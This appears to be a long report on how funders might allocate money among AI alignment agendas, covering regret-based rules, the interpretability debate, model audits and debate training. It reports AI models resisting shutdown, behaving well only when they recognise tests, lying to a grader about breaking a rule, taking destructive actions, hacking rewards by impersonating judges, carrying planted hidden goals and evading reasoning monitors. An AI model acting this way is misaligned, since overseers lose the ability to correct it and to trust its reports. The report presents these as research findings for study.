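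Early spending does better because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less, since the company's AI models and computing capacity are still limited. But the main case assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI becomes more capable. If today's methods don't carry over, much of that knowledge could become useless when the danger is greatest. Later spending could also do better if safety research became much more productive as AI improved, though in this model its productivity would have to more than triple over the period.

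**Committing before the facts are known.** Gan then supposes that the regulator must set constant shares without knowing how safety research works. The 13 possibilities differ in how productive the research is, how well its results transfer to stronger models and whether danger continues after the period ends. In three of them, safety work also speeds up capability research. The regulator picks the affordable rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the constant rule that would be best if the truth were known.

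In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen rule was never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the informed choice, whatever the size of the service budget. If safety work does advance capability, the gap reaches 5.9 points in the main case. This is because customers get better models sooner, which offsets some of the service they gave up, and an informed regulator would have used that leeway for more safety research.

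A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is zero because no other affordable constant rule does better.

The model treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't rank interpretability against oversight. But its results suggest that funders should find out early which agendas also advance capabilities. In the main case, learning this removed all 5.9 points of regret, while learning whether safety research was unproductive removed none. Gan assumes that the test is free and always right, which no real test would be.

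### Disagreements about values, and false successes

Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had a related policy for choosing between whole causes. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor or preventing global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's policy was to put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

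Karnofsky's main argument depends on strong uncertainty about which worldview is best and sharply diminishing returns within each. Suppose that ten times the money does only twice the good, and that one worldview is five times as good as each of nine others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it does 5 under the best one. Giving the whole budget to the best worldview does 10 units of good, while dividing it equally among all ten does 5 + 9 = 14.

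This is an expected-value argument, but Karnofsky also gives one that doesn't require comparing the worldviews on a single scale. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money must also support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. With the returns above, each person would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause if they became rich, but would gain far more if someone else did.

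Karnofsky didn't recommend the policy to small donors, or to anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest. It suits alignment agendas best when a funder has enough money to fund all the good opportunities in each agenda.

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that for a funder, a false positive (pursuing a research programme that unexpectedly fails) is much worse than a false negative (ignoring a good one). Worley expects advanced AI to end in either great success or catastrophe. On this view, missing a good method only delays the benefits of AI, while trusting a bad one could be fatal. Worley concludes that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer assumptions that are less likely to produce false positives.

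Other things often aren't equal, as one of Worley's examples shows. Methods that assume AI systems have no minds are less likely to produce false positives, because they should work whether or not the systems have minds. But Worley thinks these methods are unlikely to succeed, and recommends the riskier assumption that AI systems do have minds.

For a funder, the argument matters most when a failure could go unnoticed. A debate experiment that plainly fails wastes the grant, but an AI evaluator that seems trustworthy and isn't could persuade a company to release a dangerous system. In the running example, AI feedback is worth about £26 million more than interpretability as the second grant if today's methods carry over. A 5% chance of a false success that does £500 million of harm would cancel almost all of that. (These figures are also illustrative.)

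Worley's argument is weaker if companies will build advanced AI whether or not anyone has a good alignment method. In that case, ignoring a programme that would have worked could lead to the same catastrophe as trusting one that fails.

### Who decides what is on the list

Regret depends on which scenarios and choices the funder writes down. Anderson and Zachary (2022) argue in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

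In the running example, a small change to the range of *q* can change the funder's choice. The regret table allows *q* to be anything from 0 to 1. If the funder rules out values below 0.15, the largest regret of oversight and AI feedback falls from 0.227 to 0.117. That is less than the 0.128 for oversight and interpretability, so the choice switches to oversight and AI feedback. If the funder also rules out values above 0.95, the largest regret of oversight and interpretability falls to 0.114 and the choice switches back.

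Anderson and Zachary also point out that regret rules can change their ranking of two options when somebody adds a third, which lets people manipulate the result. Suppose a supporter of foundational theory proposes a £40 million institute with a 0.75 chance of success if today's methods don't carry over, and no chance if they do. The best available result if they don't carry over rises from 0.227 to 0.75, so the largest regret from funding oversight and interpretability together rises to 0.59. For interpretability and theory together, it stays at 0.523, which is now the smallest of any option. The institute's own largest regret is 0.824, so it gets no money, but proposing it has moved £20 million from oversight to theory.

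This behaviour is partly defensible. If the institute really had a 0.75 chance, the funder would have learned that it could do much better in the bad case than it had thought, and giving that up would be a real loss. But someone could invent the 0.75, so the funder should have people with no stake in a proposal check its figures before adding it to the list.

Discarding dominated options, as Baker and colleagues do, is harder to manipulate. Adding the institute would lengthen the list of surviving options, but it wouldn't remove any of the three surviving pairs or change how they compare. However, the funder still has to choose among the options that remain.

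To handle the choice of scenarios, a funder can try several ranges and report where the answer changes. In the example, cutting the same amount from both ends of the range always leaves oversight and interpretability ahead. That is some reassurance for a funder with no reason to trust optimists more than pessimists, but it treats 0.5 as the natural middle, and that figure was a guess.

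## Fund deep understanding, or fund what passes a test of usefulness

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to aim for, so a funder who has decided to support them still has to choose which kind of work to fund. The running example leaves out this choice because it gives the whole field a single chance of success, 0.20. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of neural networks. It now picks specific safety problems and judges its methods by whether they pass a test of usefulness. Other researchers still want complete understanding, some would rather follow their curiosity, and sceptics would spend less on the field.

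The argument also matters for the other agendas, because some participants doubt that anyone should ask researchers for a theory of change.

### Four theories of change

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, listed 20 theories of change for interpretability. Four of them come up most often in the current debate.

One is auditing models for hidden aims before release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) as a brain scan that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power. Auditors can show that a model is deceiving people with a single clear piece of evidence, but showing that it isn't is much harder, because they have to rule out deception everywhere in the network. In a companion post, Google DeepMind recommends looking for evidence of deception in particular cases.

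Interpretability could also help people find the causes of bad behaviour. Suppose a model puts a security hole into the code that a company uses to monitor it. The model may have been scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate), or it may have misunderstood the task. The company should raise the alarm in the first case and fix an ordinary fault in the second. But Google DeepMind's researchers didn't need to look inside the model to investigate a milder case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it had two conflicting instructions, to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

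Researchers can also check whether training worked by comparing a model before and after a safety method is applied. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei proposes alternating between training Anthropic's model Claude on written principles and using interpretability to check whether it has taken on the intended character. This would make interpretability more valuable to a funder who also supports learning from AI feedback.

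The most ambitious hope is to predict how models will behave. Amodei thinks interpretability is uniquely valuable because it could, in principle, let people work out what a model would do in a situation they can't test. He compares this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that will soon break. Some researchers go further and hope to find general principles that would predict the behavior of future models.

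A funder can support research into the causes of models' behavior without believing that anyone will ever fully understand a large model. Proving that a model is harmless, or predicting how models that don't exist yet will behave, would take far more understanding than anyone has now.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered Google DeepMind within a week. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons to keep aiming for complete understanding. (He was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.)

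The first is that researchers often can't tell from behaviour which explanation is right, for example whether a model is scheming or honest. Gao compares behavioural testing to finding a software fault by printing out a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's inner state, can reveal at once that the programmer has made several wrong assumptions.

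Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would break it. If they only know that it has worked so far, it could stop working without warning.

Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. For example, they can replace part of a model's internal activity with the activity their explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Few people want to do this, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an older, looser one. A funder could help by paying for rigour that journals and employers don't reward.

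One reader of Gao's post objected that the goal is unattainable because AI systems contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Someone who settles for good but uncertain answers is already close to the pragmatic position. The reader still wanted some funding for ambitious work because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

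Another reader argued that practical tools have limited usefulness. If developers train a model to satisfy a deception detector, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. With a deeper understanding, developers might be able to correct the cause of the deception.

In the running example, interpretability had an illustrative 0.8 chance of producing a tool that works and a 0.5 chance that the tool would then work on stronger models, or 0.4 overall. If a full understanding, once achieved, had a 0.9 chance of carrying over to stronger models, and nothing else changed, aiming for it would be the better choice if the chance of achieving it were above about 0.44. If success were also worth £400 million instead of £200 million, a chance above about 0.22 would be enough. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, and calls it a big bet with a big payoff.

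### Amodei's deadline

In a 2025 essay, Amodei argued for speeding up interpretability research. He would bet strongly that interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that deploying them without knowing how they work would be basically unacceptable. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei urged other companies to spend more on it too, and thought the field suited academics because much of the work needs little computing power.

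These dates are a problem for funders because, on Amodei's own forecasts, the powerful systems would probably arrive before the reliable diagnosis. He answered that partial progress still helps, and that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

In January 2026 Amodei presented interpretability as one of four defences, alongside better training, monitoring with public disclosure, and action by industry and governments. He said Anthropic now used it to audit new models before release. In September he called for slower AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that he called the pace a warning sign. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls Amodei's new essay a real reversal. Ball attributes the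 change to AI systems now helping to build their successors and to the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

A slowdown would make slow research more valuable, because more of it would finish in time. But a funder can't count on a slowdown. Amodei's call for more time suggests that he no longer expects interpretability to mature in time at the current pace.

### The pragmatic case

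The Google DeepMind team changed course partly because it was disappointed with its progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features. For months the researchers improved a score for how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, without knowing what a better score would make possible. They learned more when they tried using the features for specific tasks and compared them with simpler methods.

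The team now recommends starting from a theory of change and choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for safety. Because the goal usually concerns future models, researchers need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

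The team's favourite example involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason, so Anthropic's tests no longer measured how it would behave otherwise. The North Star was to stop models acting differently under test, and the proxy task was to suppress Sonnet's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers did this by subtracting a single pattern from the model's internal activity, and some of the bad behaviour returned. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the researchers found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, and that the field's long effort at complete understanding had contributed nothing to finding it.

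A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop the deception, then try it. A funder could similarly ask any applicant what they would be able to predict or do if their explanation were right.

A bad proxy can mislead a funder as badly as having no proxy. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes that it is about to lie. It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss real deception. The pragmatic approach also assumes that future systems will resemble current ones closely enough for the proxies to be informative. The team thinks the first truly dangerous systems probably will, at least if they arrive soon.

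Tests of usefulness can also push out the work that interpretability researchers are best placed to do. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and a test that counts only the result favours whoever gets it with the least effort. A project that taught people a lot about a model would struggle to get its next grant if a well-written prompt did better on the test.

### Time limits as a funding rule

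Google DeepMind lets researchers begin a project by exploring freely, without a proxy task, but only for a fixed period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. Researchers then look for a test that would show whether they have found something real and useful. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and after that they should try another approach or another problem. Projects with slower experiments, such as designing new kinds of network, get more time.

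Suppose that 1 idea in 25 is good and that an idea takes ten weeks to pursue fully. Half of the good ideas show promise within two weeks, and bad ideas never do. Researchers who drop everything unpromising after two weeks will drop half of the good ideas. But they spend only about 2.2 weeks on the average idea, so they make about 2.3 times as many discoveries in a year as they would by pursuing every idea fully. The two-week limit reduces discoveries only if fewer than about a fifth of good ideas show promise in time.

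The limit could still reduce the total value of the discoveries if slow-starting ideas are worth more than about 3.6 times as much as the others. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be the case, because basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few unpredictable discoveries account for much of its value. Team members disagree about how much weight to give this, but agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work. The team argues for more pragmatism because it thinks researchers already do too much of the work they find most appealing.

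No funder could review its grants every two weeks, but a funder could give a team a year's money and ask it to set its own limits, or make renewal depend on a test both sides agreed on when the grant began. Google DeepMind also makes an exception for people with a good track record, such as a small team at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey. That team explores a question freely until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tests mainly to confirm the answer. Google DeepMind thinks the team can safely work this way but most researchers can't, so even the pragmatic approach depends partly on judging people.

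### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied to Google DeepMind that reasoning in terms of theories of change and payoffs within ten years is a mistake, because it steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

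Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, even if nobody can be sure in advance that they will be enough.

Ngo doesn't think a deep theory of intelligence is the only way to avoid disaster. He thinks incremental engineering might work, but only with luck, and that it can also do harm. He considers interpretability and the theory of idealised agents roughly the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. Shah thinks any part of the field, including the scientific parts, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that incremental work reduces risk on balance.

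The example of Newton and Darwin is weaker than it looks, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded. A funder also has to pay for the ones who found nothing, and the example doesn't show how many of those there were. US energy research partly supports each side, since its biggest successes were unpredictable, as Ngo would expect, but came from modest projects. Another reader objected that, in AI, curiosity also drove much of the research that made the technology dangerous.

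David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, defends curiosity with a different story, about Galileo (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Galileo made a powerful telescope from Venetian glass and showed it to Venice's senators, who doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is, since people can now take apart a second kind of intelligence.

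A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, but had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is more useful to a funder, who couldn't have known what Galileo would see but could have known that astronomers were arguing about whether the Earth moves and that he had a new instrument that might settle the matter. People buying spectacles for practical use had also paid for the skills that made his lenses possible.

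### If the payoffs can't be known

If Ngo is right, most of the valuation methods lack information they depend on. An expected value leaves out the most valuable results of basic research, because nobody can describe them yet. A pilot grant helps only if the funder can recognise a promising result, and the early stages of a great discovery may look unremarkable. A regret table can't include a state of the world that nobody has thought of. Diversification is affected least, since a funder can often see that two agendas rest on different assumptions without knowing what either will produce.

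A funder in this position would judge people and questions instead of payoffs. It would ask whether the answer would matter whatever design future AI has, whether a new tool or a new kind of model has made the question answerable, and whether the researcher has found things that others missed. It would make long grants with few milestones and look at the discoveries afterwards. It could set aside a fixed share of its budget for these grants, as Open Philanthropy did for causes whose benefits it couldn't compare.

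Ngo's favoured areas correspond to interpretability and foundational theory. In the running example, that pair is worth only about +£12.8 million, compared with +£45.6 million for scalable oversight and interpretability. Ngo could reply that the example treats every success in oversight as a gain, although such work might do harm, and assigns no value to theoretical discoveries that nobody has imagined.

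Judging people also has risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, blames a culture of "genius worship" for keeping money and talent in mechanistic interpretability for years. He was referring to the reputation of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of the field. A funder who backs admired people without asking what their work will achieve has no obvious way to decide when to stop.

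### The sceptics

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) criticized interpretability's theories of change one by one, two years before Google DeepMind's announcement. Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He expected that if a company found deception in a model, ordinary prompting would have revealed it.

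Segerie was especially doubtful about auditing. One plan was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones, but a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. Danger usually comes from the way many harmless parts work together. A deceptive model also doesn't have to be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It might behave well while people are watching and have no plan to seize power until an opportunity arises. On prediction, he noted that researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain phenomena others had already discovered by watching models' behaviour.

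Some of this has held up well. Google DeepMind found black-box methods, which don't look inside the model, surprisingly effective, and the shutdown investigation went much as Segerie would have predicted. Sonnet's awareness of being tested is a counterexample, because it made behavioural tests unreliable and the Google DeepMind team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better than intervening inside the model.

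Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a broader argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published that May in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. A large model takes up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. After reviewing a decade of methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them, they recommend cutting resources for mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

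This is a strong argument against seeking complete explanations, but a much weaker one against explaining a single incident, where most of the model's detail may not matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing each step. This is still interpretability in the broad sense, and Anthropic's change to Sonnet was an example of it. A funder who accepted their argument might therefore move some money to other interpretability projects instead of taking it all out of the field.

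### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team, long the best-known supporter of full understanding, has also moved towards the pragmatic position. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models completely, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalise.

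The reasons differ from Google DeepMind's. Lindsey emphasises growing demand, because models have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Black-box methods may also be getting less reliable, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than Anthropic's earlier models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, Segerie's advice to rely on simpler methods will become harder to follow.

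For an outside funder, the change at Anthropic may strengthen the case for deep understanding, even if the pragmatists are right about which work is more useful on average. Two leading companies now fund pragmatic interpretability themselves, so a grant for more of it may add little, while the long-term work they have cut back could be short of money. Google DeepMind believed in December 2025 that most of the field still preferred curiosity-driven research, but couldn't easily tell how many people were really attempting full understanding. Arb Research's headcounts don't separate the two kinds of work. A funder could commission a better count for far less than a grant.

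## What interpretability and its rivals have delivered

Interpretability has helped at least one leading company examine its models before release, and nobody has shown as much for debate or foundational theory. But simple methods have often done as well as elaborate ones, so funders can learn little from a result in any agenda until someone has compared it with the simplest alternative.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

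The best single case for interpretability is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 behaved unethically in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the situation looked like a test.

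Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent the idea of being tested. They took ten from a sparse autoencoder and found four by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one labeled as a fictional scenario and one labeled as a real one. Steering means adding or subtracting such a direction while the model runs.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The most effective ones also made it misbehave in 8–9% of the scenarios, and most of the others in 1–5% or none. Subtracting ten random features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect.

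The 8% figure is an unreliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It comes from the top result of 14, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible, so the optimizer's curse applies. Even without that problem, 8 cases in 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

Steering also had less effect in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier ones.

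The audit was a success for interpretability, but it is weaker evidence for its more elaborate tools. The sparse autoencoder did no better overall than the pairs of prompts, which take minutes to write. It's also unclear whether the finding changed a decision, since Anthropic released the model and recommended more realistic tests.

### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activity in one layer of a model, which is a long list of numbers *h*. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates the activity as a weighted sum:

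*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

For any one input, almost all the weights *a* are zero. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and using too many features at once. The features have no names at first. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, people label them after training, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly.

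Researchers have used these features to discover things they weren't looking for. Some features, for example, indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. In the Sonnet audit, researchers compared the model at different points in its training and noticed that a feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" had become more active during behavioural tests. They could not have built a probe for this without already suspecting it.

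Sparse autoencoders have done worse when researchers knew what they wanted to find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a classifier built from a few readable features was mostly no better at handling unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, although the team had expected it to be. An ordinary probe uses the model's raw activations. The features were similarly disappointing for removing unwanted knowledge from a model.

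The team therefore cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them a powerful tool for exploration, but thinks anyone with a specific question should collect examples designed to answer it. The team judged the technique useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was spending on it. A funder could accept that judgement and still pay for a project that explores a new model with an autoencoder someone else has trained.

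In 2025, OpenAI researchers including Leo Gao trained small language models with nearly all their connections set to zero, to make the models easier to understand. They could then isolate the few parts, called a circuit, that handle a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed at the task without it.

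Ordinary models of similar ability need much larger circuits for the same tasks, so the method produces simpler explanations. But sparse models need far more computing power to reach the same ability, and those in the study were tiny compared with commercial models. The work supports the hope that some networks can be fully understood, though it is still far from explaining why a commercial model deceived someone.

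### Explanations in plain English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method from Anthropic that skips the labelling step. The method trains two modified copies of a model together. The first turns the activity *h* into a short English text, and the second reconstructs *h* from the text alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The idea is that the text must contain much of the information in *h* if the second copy can rebuild *h* from it. The finished versions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

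Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

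This case comes closer than most to showing a tool changing a decision, because it gave Anthropic a specific fault to correct. Searching the training data for mismatched languages would probably have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to think of doing that.

The method also picks up cases where a model is aware it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% of problems in a standard programming test, compared with under 1% in real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test questions more realistic, the signs usually became rarer, as they should if the measurement is meaningful. But the percentages are only useful for comparing tests, since in a blackmail scenario the method detected less awareness than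 the model openly expressed.

A more serious problem is that the explanations often contain false statements. Some describe phrases that don't appear in the model's input. Researchers can catch those mistakes by checking the text, but they have no such check for statements about the model's reasoning. They put more trust in general themes, especially ones that recur over several words, and try to confirm them by other methods. The method also generates about 500 tokens (word fragments) for every point it examines, so running it over a whole long conversation takes too much compute to be practical.

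*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool, a language model trained to take in another model's internal activity and answer researchers' questions about it. Its answer may be a plausible guess prompted by the question, though, and its failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activity and the oracle being able to put it into words. If an auditor asks about deception and the oracle reports none, the oracle may just be unable to describe it.

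### Finding a planted goal

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether others can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. Other researchers, who didn't know the goal, had to work out what was wrong with the model.

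Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the investigator, so they could run it many times with different tools. According to Anthropic, the agent found the underlying goal in 12–15% of attempts when it had the natural-language method and no access to the training data. Without that method it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders made no reliable difference. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the odd habits.

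When the agent could search the early training documents, an ordinary text search, the cheapest method, usually led it to the invented biases, and the natural-language method added nothing. Searching was easy in this case because the answer was written in those documents. Interpretability would be most valuable for finding goals that a model develops by itself, which may not appear in any document.

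Even with the improvement, the agent missed the goal in about six out of seven attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them at 13% each would find the goal at least once about 75% of the time, but the auditors would still have to tell correct reports from wrong ones.

The agent also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because the researchers applied the method to a layer where earlier work had found traces of the planted goal. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models.

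### What companies learn from their newest models

Reading a model's written reasoning can be enough to explain its behavior, as it was when Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The team tried this first because methods that examine a model's internals are expensive to run on a model that large.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be less dependable with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade this monitoring, at least when researchers told them to try. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is therefore more a reason for concern about the monitoring method than about Astra's conduct.

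Anthropic now regularly uses methods that examine a model's internals in its audits. For Claude Mythos Preview, it measured the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and ran the same kind of steering experiment as on Sonnet 4.5. In one training task, the instructions ruled out macros (shortcuts that automate part of a program). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The natural-language explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader, which the model's written output didn't mention. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internal activity indicated it knew they were wrong.

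These findings help explain bad behaviour, but they have not yet given companies much assurance that a model is safe. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are behavioural evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. An audit that looks inside a model and finds nothing doesn't establish this either.

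### Debate as a training method

The best recent result for scalable oversight comes from an experiment that also tested its closest competitor, learning from AI feedback. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems. The only training signal was a weaker Gemini model's verdicts on its solutions. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to see when the judge was wrong.

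They compared plain learning from AI feedback with debate. In the first, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the trained model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that favoured the solution, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for breaking the format or word limit.

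Plain AI feedback worked at first. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from slightly below the judge's own score of about 67% to 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge (reward hacking). About 30% of the way through training, roughly nine in ten solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, or similar commentary.

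With debate, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. An improvement of two percentage points is small, but the stability is valuable. When nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Showing the judge two solutions side by side and making the model number its steps each gave worse results than plain AI feedback. Debate therefore beat these methods as well as the baseline, though it took more training to reach its peak.

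Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers think debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only maths, where a judge can check the steps. A persuasive falsehood about policy or ethics may be much harder to detect.

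### Debate with human judges

Scalable oversight is meant to help people, and the evidence that it does is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in short written turns, each defending one of the statements, and the participants chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which could be true or false.

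| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with several judges and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate looks large partly because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, it scored only about nine points higher than the people with a single adviser. The improvement on related subjects could easily have been due to chance. Groups of judges using weighted votes did best.

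Debate helped weaker AI models less than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges produced no significant improvement. This matters because AI judges would be much cheaper than people for training a model on millions of answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate improved the judge by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The other two pairs showed no effect. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Five pairs are too few to establish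 a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

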